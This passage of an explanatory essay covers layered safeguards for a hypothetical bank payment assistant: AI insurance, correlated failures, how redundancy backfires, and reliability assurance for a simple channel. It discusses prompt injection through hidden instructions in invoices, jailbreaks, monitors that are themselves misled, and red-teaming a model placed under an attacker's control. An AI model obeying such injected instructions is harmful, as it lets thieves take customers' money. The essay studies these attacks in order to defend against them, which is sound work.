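Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other responses to moral hazard. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, monitor what customers do, refuse cover to those who don't follow safety standards, and reject claims from those who broke the policy's terms. Under the blanket bond, for example, cover for an employee ends automatically once the bank knows the employee has been dishonest, so the insurer doesn't pay for later thefts if the bank keeps a known thief at the till. An insurer could treat a known jailbreak the same way and suspend cover for an assistant until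 the bank blocks the jailbreak.

Conditions can also have bad effects. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny cover for executives' personal liability because of a safety problem reported inside their company. This would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage anyone from reporting it. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, acknowledges that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging people to tick boxes or hide information. In his model, insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates.

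With AI, the company that buys the insurance often can't fix the fault. The bank can improve its monitor, but only the developer can retrain the model. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that if insurance covers every loss and the developer has no liability, the developer will spend too little on safety. It also warns that insured companies may start using agents for higher-stakes work.

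### New AI policies and new exclusions

Most insurance for AI failures comes from policies that don't mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that this "silent" coverage accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risks, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from autumn 2026 reprinted by Hindustan Times. Because a silent policy neither includes nor excludes AI risks, the company and its insurer may disagree after a loss about what the policy covers.

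In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The other two remove only part of that coverage. None would matter much to the payment assistant, since general liability policies don't usually cover stolen money. Some insurers want to go further. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no plans to do so yet.

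Insurers' retreat from covering AI losses is far from complete. The law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) argues that many traditional policies still cover them. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), written in December, finds that insurers have not widely added AI exclusions to cyber policies. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, the victim's policy would typically cover unauthorised access whether a person or an agent was responsible. The company that ran the agents might have more trouble, because its liability policy will generally pay only if someone shows that the company itself did something wrong. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

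Other insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, often after testing the customer's system. Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January and includes an independent certification of the system with each policy. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Armilla also checks whether the customer manages risk to international standards, and refuses to cover medical diagnostics or mental health applications. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Munich Re also offers up to $50 million for model errors. In September 2026 CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy, following Beazley's launch of AI cover (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026).

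A policy from Cowbell comes closest to covering the risks of a payment assistant. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it can cover misdirected transactions and agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval. However, it is for small and medium-sized American businesses and doesn't go on sale until 1 January 2027.

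The amount of new cover is easy to overstate. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations where it found a position, 53% were claims of cover, 27% were silent and 20% were exclusions. These findings rely mostly on insurers' public statements, so the share that would lead to a payment is probably lower. Some of the alarm about gaps comes from companies that sell policies to fill them, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some people in the industry think the warnings are overblown for this reason.

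### Counting losses before they happen

Insurers are cautious partly because AI failures strain the conditions that make a risk insurable. One condition is being able to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had less than two years of experience when Leung and colleagues wrote, and Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, doesn't publish detailed losses. The available cover also doesn't match the record of incidents. Seven of the products claimed to cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from a model's training data, but Leung and colleagues found no incidents caused by it in a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Only three products claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

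Insurers therefore rely heavily on tests, which can work for ordinary errors. If a bank's chatbot misstates a fee in two of every 1,000 realistic test conversations, the insurer can use that rate as a reasonable starting point for estimating next year's claims. Tests work much less well against an adaptive attacker, because a miss rate measured in May could be useless in June if someone publishes a jailbreak.

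Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that visibly priced the combination of all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. For agents that have all three, they recommend removing one before looking for insurance.

### One flaw, every policyholder

Insurers also need losses that don't all arrive at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs €100,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling €1 million. If the failures are independent, it will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 600, so €2 million is nearly always enough.

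Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that somebody finds a flaw affecting every copy. Claims still average €1 million a year, but most years have none and a bad year has 1,000, worth €100 million in total. The €2 million would pay two cents for each euro lost. Even if only a tenth of the risk came from the shared flaw, a €100 million year would still happen about once in 1,000 years.

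An insurer could keep €100 million ready for that year, but its customers would have to pay for keeping it available. If investors wanted 5% a year for putting the money at risk, each company would pay €5,000 on top of its expected loss of €1,000, and many would go without insurance. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He was more worried about a failure in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this accumulation of losses.

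They suggest that companies could reduce it by using more than one model provider. This should help if one provider has an outage, but perhaps less if an attacker finds a wording that fools many models, since judges from different companies tended to miss the same dangerous actions in Yang's tests. Investors could also take on part of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a defined event occurs. Nobody has yet agreed on a suitable event for AI. A provider's outage, for example, is easy to verify but may have little to do with how much its customers lose.

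The start-up Harbor could face the same problem with its own safeguard. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor will have a strong reason to build a good monitor, because it pays when the monitor fails. But if all its customers use the same monitor, one gap could produce claims from all of them.

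### Losses that money can't make good

Insurance also works best when money can replace what the victim lost. A customer who loses €1,900 to a thief and gets €1,900 back is almost as well off as before. If the assistant reveals her medical bills to a stranger, a payment may compensate her but can't restore her privacy. If an AI system contributes to someone's death, an insurer can support the family but can't undo the loss.

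Very large losses can exceed what insurers will cover. The chief executive of the insurer Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A government could extend the limit by promising to pay for losses above a certain amount, as the United States does for terrorism, because it can spread the cost over taxpayers who were not harmed.

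If a catastrophe killed most people or destroyed the financial system, there might be no insurer or government able to pay and few people left to compensate. Insurance can't count as a layer of defense against such an event, whatever the policy's limit.

Trout thinks insurers could still help prevent catastrophic accidents by demanding more care beforehand. He proposes that governments require a few major AI developers to insure against them, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers own together. This might work for a disaster the insurer could survive, but an insurer can lose only what it has. One with €1 billion would lose the same €1 billion in a €10 billion disaster as in one that ended civilisation, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the second. If its inspections make such a disaster less likely, the owner should count the safeguards they improve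 as protection, but not the promise of payment.

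## When another layer makes the system worse

A layer that stops no attacks may still do harm beyond its cost and the honest requests it blocks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear plants, and few people asked whether the guards might do damage. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that they might, because each added guard can bring in a new danger, guards can leave the work to each other, and managers who feel safer can take more risks. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to nuclear plants, so it also applies to a bank's guards and to the staff who approve its assistant's payments.

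### A new part brings new ways to fail

One of Sagan's examples is aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another stops, but any engine may also explode and destroy the aircraft. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) illustrates this with an imaginary, very unreliable design. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can otherwise fly on a single engine. The table shows the consequences.

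| Engines | All fail without exploding | At least one explodes | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.007% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The second engine makes the plane safer, but the third and fourth add more danger than they remove. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines than with more.

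Adding a guard can make a vault less secure, because the guard might work for the thieves. Suppose each guard independently has a 0.5% chance of working for them, and any guard can switch off the alarm alone. The chance that at least one guard works for the thieves is 2% with four guards and 9.5% with 20.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule. A force of 20 has about a 0.45% chance of including two traitors. If switching off the alarm takes two people, the 20 guards are therefore safer in this respect than four who can each do it alone. This calculation assumes that one guard being a traitor doesn't make another more likely to be one, so it fails if, for example, a traitor gets his cousin hired.

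Bunn also added to Sagan's worries, warning that an owner who wants more guards quickly may overwork the existing ones, check recruits less carefully or hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all three were happening at some American nuclear plants after the regulator ordered tighter security in response to the 2001 attacks.

The bank faces the same choice with the staff who approve payments. If any one of them can release a held payment, each new approver gives thieves another person to bribe and another password to steal. If two must agree, a thief has to compromise two approvers, so adding more is much less risky.

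### Leaving the check to someone else

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people do a job less carefully because they believe others will do it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Switches installed upside down apparently caused the crash, and more than 100 people had taken part in reviews without catching the mistake. This is only suggestive evidence of shirking, since many of them may never have looked at the switches.

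Shirking could in principle make a large guard force less effective than a small one. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and every additional guard lowers each guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried gentler assumptions, in which every additional guard lowers each guard's chance by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

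| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of current value | Each loses 5% of current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on an assumption that nobody has measured. Bunn considers the first column implausible because many sites employ far more than six guards, and experienced people evidently don't think those guards are useless. But Sagan points out that officials also add guards to be seen doing something after a disaster, so the existence of large forces is weak evidence that they work. Bunn's stronger objection is that each guard might become more effective as the force grows. Some guards at nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but with more colleagues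 beside them they might stay and fight.

Mock attacks could help show whether guards shirk, but guards know when an exercise is taking place and are unlikely to shirk during it. A bank can test the people who approve payments more realistically by adding simulated fraudulent payments to their ordinary work without warning.

Suppose one approver, who knows that nobody else will check, misses 10% of fraudulent payments. The bank adds a second approver, and each now misses 40% because they rely on the other. Even if they fail independently, 16% of fraudulent payments get past both. Two approvers do better than one did alone only if each misses less than about 32%. They may also fail together, since someone who sees a colleague's approval will tend to trust it. The bank could hide that approval and have one person check the account number while the other phones the supplier.

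### Spending the added safety

Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. In Norman's example, a machine has a second detector to stop it going too far, and its operators become willing to run past the first limit because they expect the second to catch any problem. Similarly, a bank that has doubled its vault guards might agree to store twice as much gold.

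The bank loses €108,300 a year through the payment assistant, in 57 thefts of €1,900, just below its €2,000 cap. Suppose a second approver halves the number of thefts, and the bank feels safe enough to raise the cap to €5,000. If thieves now ask for €4,900 each time, they will take about €140,000 a year. The bank loses more than before once the average theft exceeds €3,800.

Raising the cap could still be sensible. Customers with large bills would benefit, and they might value that more than the extra safety. The danger is greater when the bank raises the cap before measuring what the approver catches, or when several departments each relax a control because of the same improvement. One department might raise the cap while another cuts the monitoring staff, both citing the new approver.

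In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated all three mechanisms in a model where managers keep hiring guards until security reaches a target. Only the danger from insiders was enough by itself to make the policy backfire, because the managers' capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while the force grew. Shirking alone wasted guards, but it made the insider problem worse when both were present, because managers hired more guards. Overcompensation alone caused no backfire, but it made the system easier for insiders to upset. Ghaffarzadegan therefore recommends expanding supervision along with the force.

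The result for shirking partly follows from the numbers in the model. A guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is 20% larger than necessary, but never below 55%. A force 20% too large is therefore 16% weaker than one of the right size, while a force twice the necessary size is 10% stronger. Hiring many more guards eventually makes the force stronger, but managers who can afford only a few more might be better off hiring none.

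### When safeguards interact

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresees, and trouble spreads too quickly for operators to understand it and step in. Adding a safeguard to such a system adds another part that can interact with all the others. Five layers can interact in 10 pairs and ten layers in 45, not counting combinations of three or more.

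A part added for safety caused the partial meltdown at Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor near Detroit. In 1959, builders installed pieces of zirconium, a metal, beneath the reactor's fuel to limit the damage if the reactor lost its coolant (Touran, 2022). One piece broke off and blocked 97% of the coolant flowing to two fuel assemblies. On 5 October 1966, with the reactor at about 30% of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut it down. Both assemblies had partly melted.

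The staff had warnings in June and August, when, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, workers noticed that coolant was leaving some assemblies at temperatures up to nearly 50% higher than others. They moved the assemblies around instead of finding the cause. The reactor had elaborate monitoring, but the Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016) reports that its staff tended to dismiss unexpected readings as anomalies. The loose piece was not found until August 1967, when a periscope revealed it, according to HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*.

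The accident shows why it isn't enough to test a safeguard only in the emergency it is meant for. The zirconium also had to be harmless during normal operation. A sturdier fixing or a prompt investigation might have prevented the accident, so it doesn't prove that such accidents are inevitable.

Software safeguards can interact just as badly. Suppose the bank's monitor cancels a suspicious payment. Another program, which the bank added so that customers wouldn't miss their bills, resubmits the failed payment. The monitor raises no alarm for the repeat, because the bank had set it to suppress duplicates after staff complained about too many alarms. Each feature is reasonable and could pass its own tests, but together they send the money to the thief.

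Airliners are good evidence against taking Perrow's argument too far. They have many backups, and Downer acknowledges that they are generally as safe as regulators predict. He attributes this accuracy mainly to long experience with similar earlier aircraft, because regulators insist that new designs closely resemble old ones. A bank that adds a new kind of AI filter every few months has no such experience.

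### The monitor as a way in

Attackers can also use a safeguard directly. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring product from the American company SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations installed an affected update, and the hackers used it to break further into a smaller number, including parts of the US government. Orion was valuable to the hackers because it needed access to much of a network to do its job, and because customers had good reason to install its updates promptly.

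A monitor for the payment assistant could create a similar opening. The assistant might see one customer's accounts at a time, while a monitor that reads every conversation and keeps copies would store every customer's private details. If the monitor is itself a language model, a hidden instruction in an invoice might reach it too. And if it can release payments as well as hold them, a thief who takes control of it can release a payment without using the assistant.

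That is a reason to restrict the monitor rather than do without one. It may need to read payment orders and freeze them, but it doesn't need to release them, change the cap or send messages outside the bank. A thief who controlled the restricted monitor could delay honest payments and let fraudulent ones through, but the cap would still apply.

### One good layer or three weak ones

Even a harmless layer uses money that could be spent elsewhere. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (2025) accepts the usual reason for spreading a budget across layers, that each further improvement to one layer tends to cost more than the last. But several weak layers may fail in the same way, and a capable attacker may get through all of them with little more effort than one. In his example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will stop government hackers who know of flaws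 that nobody else has discovered.

Suppose the bank can afford either one layer that misses 10% of attacks or three that each miss 30%. If the three fail independently, 0.3³ = 2.7% of attacks get past all of them, so the single layer lets through almost four times as many. The table shows how this changes in the beta-factor model, which divides failures into independent failures and those with a common cause.

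| Share of each weak layer's failures that has a common cause | Attacks that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 15.3% |

The break-even point is about 30%, where the common cause lets through 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of attacks and separate failures let through about another 0.9%. At that point the three layers are no better than the single one, and they will probably refuse more honest requests. The bank therefore needs to estimate how often the layers fail together in order to choose between the two designs.

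The calculation also assumes that the bank knows how good the single layer is. If that layer stopped nothing, every attack would get through, whereas if one of three independent layers stopped nothing, the other two would still let through only 9%. A safety engineer might therefore want a second layer even behind an excellent first one. Delaney would reply that somebody still has to decide how to divide the budget.

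Lohn (2019) is more optimistic in *Defense in Depth: The Basics of Blockade and Delay*. In his mathematical model, which also allows for a limited budget, the number of layers a defender needs grows more slowly than the number of attackers. For example, if independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, one extra layer offsets a tenfold increase in attackers. This is compatible with Delaney's warning, because many ordinary attackers pose a different problem from a single attacker who can defeat every layer in the same way.

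### The weak door that nobody repairs

Delaney also worries that making a highly capable AI system do what people intend may seem so hard that most researchers build smaller layers around the problem and never really try to solve it. Something similar happened with the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had a backup at every joint.

Each space shuttle booster came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The second ring was a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a test in 1977 showed that pressure made the joint open slightly, although its designers had expected it to close. A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and a memo in January 1979 warned that the second ring had proved unsatisfactory as a seal in tests.

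In 1980 NASA nevertheless classified the joint as having a backup, while acknowledging in the same document that nobody could verify the second ring would work once pressure in the motor passed 40% of its expected maximum. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a first ring. As such damage recurred, NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, increased the amount they considered acceptable. Managers never recommended redesigning the joint or pausing flights until it was fixed. On 28 January 1986 a joint leaked during launch, and all seven people aboard died.

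Downer suggests that overconfidence in the second ring might have led to the decision to launch. That can't be the whole explanation, because NASA withdrew the classification in December 1982 and kept flying. The Presidential Commission also describes ignored memos and a concern with costs. But confidence in the second ring outlasted the classification. A later record quoted by the commission lists a leak check, which confirmed that the second ring was in place, as one reason for not delaying a flight.

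People who rely on a backup can reply that it gives them time to repair the first layer. This is a good reply for the payment assistant, since a bank that waited for a model that resists every hidden instruction might wait forever. Thiokol had a similar justification. In his July 1985 memo, *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, Boisjoly described the accepted position as flying without fear of failure while engineers ran studies that would eventually lead to a solution. He called this position mistaken and wrote that it had changed drastically after one joint's first ring never sealed and gas eroded the second.

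The bank can test the model without its other layers to see whether it is using the time they provide to fix the weakness or just getting used to it. The model now follows 30% of the hidden instructions it reads. If successive versions follow 20% and then 12% of equally difficult new ones, the other layers are giving the bank useful time for repair. If the figure is still 30% after two years, and the bank has meanwhile raised its caps, the layers have probably become a substitute for repair. The figure might also stay the same because the problem is hard, so it matters whether somebody is responsible for fixing it, with a budget and a date for deciding what to do if the repair fails.

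When a later layer stops an attack that the model let through, the bank should also record it as a failure of the model, even though no money was lost. The shuttle programme's manager told the Presidential Commission that missing requirements for reporting problems, poor trend analysis and misstatements about how critical the parts were had all affected the decision to launch. The bank's monthly report could have the same gaps if it gives only the amount stolen.

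### Testing a proposed layer

Suppose the bank is choosing between a second language model that reads each invoice and an employee who phones suppliers to confirm new account numbers. Before paying for either layer, the bank can ask what that layer would catch that the others miss, what new weaknesses it would create, who would become less careful because of it, and what else the money could buy.

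| | Second language model | Phone call to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What it catches that the others miss | Perhaps little, since the same text may mislead it | A real bill with the thief's account number on it |
| What it newly exposes | Every customer's invoices, if thieves get into it | Staff to a fake supplier, if they use the phone number on the invoice |
| Who may relax | Staff who answer the monitor's alarms | Customers who confirm new recipients in the app |

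To see whether the model or the phone calls are worth the money, the bank should test both on attacks that got past its existing layers, because an option that detects many other attacks may only catch ones those layers already stop. Suppose each option costs €20,000 a year, and in these tests the model catches 15% of the attacks and the phone calls catch 70%. The bank now loses €108,300 a year, so the model would save about €16,000, which is less than it costs, and the calls would save about €76,000.

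The bank could also spend €30,000 a year to halve the failure rates of its monitor and staff. Today that would be a good investment, because it would save about €53,000. But suppose the bank introduces the calls first, and they catch the same 70% of the attacks that this improvement would have stopped. The improvement would then save only about €16,000, which is less than it costs. The bank should therefore recalculate the savings after adding each layer.

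## What evidence would justify trust in the whole

Deciding whether to trust the layers together requires accurate figures for what they catch, as does recalculating the savings from each layer. A clean record is a poor substitute, because a year without thefts may mean that the bank's layers work or that no competent thief has tried them. The vault in Antwerp had a clean record until February 2003. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions telephone switches in the American Bell system that reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

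Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use "assurance" to mean the process of justifying a claim that a system will never, or only very rarely, cause certain harms, so that it is rational to believe the claim. The claim has to state a use, a threat and a period. "The payment assistant is safe" is too vague to justify, but a bank could check the claim that "over the next six months, an outsider who sends invoices to our customers can't take more than €2,000 a day from any of them." The evidence for that claim would not cover a dishonest employee, or the assistant's use for paying salaries if the bank later allowed it.

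### Three million clean trials

The obvious way to support a claim is to test the system many times. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

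A system also has a good chance of passing only if its true failure rate is well below the claimed rate. If its true rate were exactly one in a million, it would complete three million trials without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with 74% if the rate were one in ten million.

Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. The chance that it will run for another 10,000 is one in 11. Aircraft designers have to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing that a system meets this limit by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

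The bank can run trials more easily than an aircraft maker, because a trial invoice takes seconds and many computers can work in parallel. Three million trials may well be feasible. Meeting the conditions behind the formula is harder. The trials have to be independent, and three million rewordings of the same ten invoices may reveal little more than the first ten did. Somebody also has to judge each result correctly, which is easy when checking whether money went to the wrong account but much harder when checking whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon.

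The trials also have to represent real use, and they can't if an attacker adapts. Suppose one hidden instruction in ten million defeats every layer. Three million random trials will probably miss it, but a thief who finds it can use it every time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even without attackers, a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use results from one environment to calculate reliability in another.

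The clean record also applies only to the version the bank tested, so updates are a problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that trying to fix one fault can introduce another, possibly worse one, and that only another long failure-free run can show that it hasn't. A developer who retrains a language model to block one jailbreak may change its response to any of the three million invoices. The bank then has to start counting again for every claim that depends on the model.

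Finding and fixing faults also improves reliability less as testing continues. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that show up most often get fixed first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users can ignore such a fault, but an attacker who discovers it can trigger it every day.

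### Evidence from design and history

Aircraft do get certified, so there must be other kinds of evidence. One is the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products met the standard, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After eight successful versions of the payment assistant, the ninth would have a 90% chance. Even that figure assumes the ninth version is similar to the first eight, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

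Testing justifies more trust when assessors also understand why a system works. In a method described by Bloomfield and Rushby, assessors first examine a design closely enough to be, say, 95% confident that it contains no faults. A period of failure-free testing can then support a prediction about ten times as long. If a new system needs 100,000 hours of safe operation in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, and the first year's experience then helps to justify a second year of operation. The method still assumes that the future will resemble the past.

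The initial 95% can't come from a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for such systems, because their behaviour comes from training on examples and nobody can follow their inner workings in enough detail. But an engineer can read all of a payment cap's code, which may be only a few lines long.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Simplex uses a simple controller to keep a complex one safe. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that such a pairing can also make the evidence easier to combine. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut the reactor down. The main one had about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was correct, so it was required to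 fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The second was hard-wired and simple enough that someone might reasonably claim it had no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call each system a channel, and call a channel perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure however long it ran. Nobody can be certain of that, so they give the simple channel a probability of being imperfect. Their result is

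P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the chance that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

Suppose the payment assistant and its filters let through 10% of attempts to send €9,000 to a new account, and the bank thinks there is a 1% chance that its €2,000 cap has any flaw that would allow such a payment. The probability that an attempt succeeds is then at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

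If the cap is perfect, none of the attempts succeed. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time the assistant does, so 10% succeed. Weighting these two success rates by the probability of each case gives 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

This calculation doesn't assume that the two channels fail independently. The similar multiplication for two invoice scanners did, and it went wrong because the scanners tended to miss the same hard invoices. Here, whether the cap contains a flaw is the same for every invoice. A skilful forgery makes the assistant more likely to fail, but it doesn't make a flaw in the cap more likely to exist. If there is a flaw, the calculation already assumes that both channels fail together every time.

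The result means that in 1,000 attempts the bank has a 99% chance of no thefts and a 1% chance of up to 100. It should not be misread as a forecast of one theft in every 1,000 attempts. A bank that could not survive 100 thefts should consider the 1% chance as well as the average.

An adaptive attacker can raise the bound only as far as the bank's doubt about the cap, which is 0.01. A thief with a reliable jailbreak reaches that limit by raising p_A from 0.1 to 1. The bound can't rise further, because the wording of an invoice can't put a flaw into a sound cap. Against this thief, making the model somewhat better at refusing doesn't improve the bound, but halving the doubt about the cap halves the bound.

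### What the argument takes for granted

The simple channel has to cover the same harm as the complex one. The cap doesn't stop a payment of €1,900, so the figure of 0.001 doesn't apply to that payment.

The simple channel must also be able to act without approval from the complex one. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005, on its way from Hong Kong to London, because the tanks feeding them had run dry. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but commands from the computer in charge no longer reached the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed, and its test did not classify both as failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check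 conditions closely tied to the safety of the whole system, since a component can meet its own specification while the system is failing. For the bank, that means checking where the money goes instead of whether the assistant completed its prescribed steps.

Assessors must honestly estimate the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, and this may be the hardest premise to meet. Littlewood and Rushby think that values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for suitable software, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing them. A manager who wants approval for a product has a reason to choose one in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby do require the owner to replace the whole channel if the final testing or analysis reveals a flaw in it, because the claim of perfection no longer holds. A mathematical proof that the software is correct can justify a lower figure, though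 Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof may contain mistakes or rely on a description of the software and its surroundings that does not match reality.

Both channels can also share a weakness, such as a mistaken idea of what the system has to prevent. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C, the probability of a common cause:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

In their example, C is one in 100,000, p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, so the total is about two in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never put the probability of common-cause failure below one in 100,000, however good the evidence looks. If the bank puts C at 1%, perhaps because the monitor and the cap both rely on a list of recipients that other software can edit, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. The bank would gain far more by protecting that list than by improving the assistant.

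Finally, the bank may be unsure of the numbers. For this case, Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule by Bev Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the bank is 95% confident that p_A is below 10% and 90% confident that p_B is below 1%, it can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 0.1%.

### Test the whole, then take it apart

Not every harm can be stopped through a simple channel, so the bank still has to test. Alotaibi and Ahmed showed that testing each layer separately can't predict how the assembled system will perform, so the bank should attack the assembled system first. It can then remove one layer at a time and attack again. Finally, it can assume that the thief fully controls the model. This assumption follows what Bloomfield and Rushby call a pure dependability perspective, in which the safety argument does not rely on the AI component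 behaving well.

The table shows the expected results for payments of €1,900, using the earlier figures. The scanner misses 10% of tampered invoices, the model follows 30% of hidden instructions, the correlation between their failures is 0.3, and the monitor and staff miss 19% of what reaches them.

| What the bank tests | Thefts per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| All layers in place | 14 |
| No scanner | 57 |
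| No monitor or staff | 71 |
| A model that obeys every instruction it reads | 19 |
| A model wholly under the thief's control | 190 |

The last two rows differ because an obedient model still has to receive the instruction, and the scanner stops 90% of tampered invoices before they reach it. A thief who already controls the model doesn't need an invoice, so the scanner doesn't help and only the monitor and staff remain. The bank can test this case without waiting for a jailbreak by putting a tester in the model's place, with the same permissions, and asking him to steal as much as he can. The tester may find routes that no invoice would have revealed, such as splitting a payment or adding an account to the list of known recipients. Even with the tester in control, a sound cap should keep the figure for a €9,000 payment at zero.

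The model's refusals prevent only five thefts per 1,000 attempts when the other layers are in place. This is useful to know before spending heavily on refusals, but the bank would need more than 1,000 attempts per test to be sure of it, because chance alone could easily produce the difference between 14 thefts and 19.

The testers should design new attacks for each arrangement. If they only replay old ones, they learn which layer stopped those attempts, but not what a thief would do once he knew the scanner was gone. A layer whose removal changes nothing may duplicate another, or may guard against something the testers didn't try. Yang's count of equivalent layers has the same limit.

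### A safety case for the payment assistant

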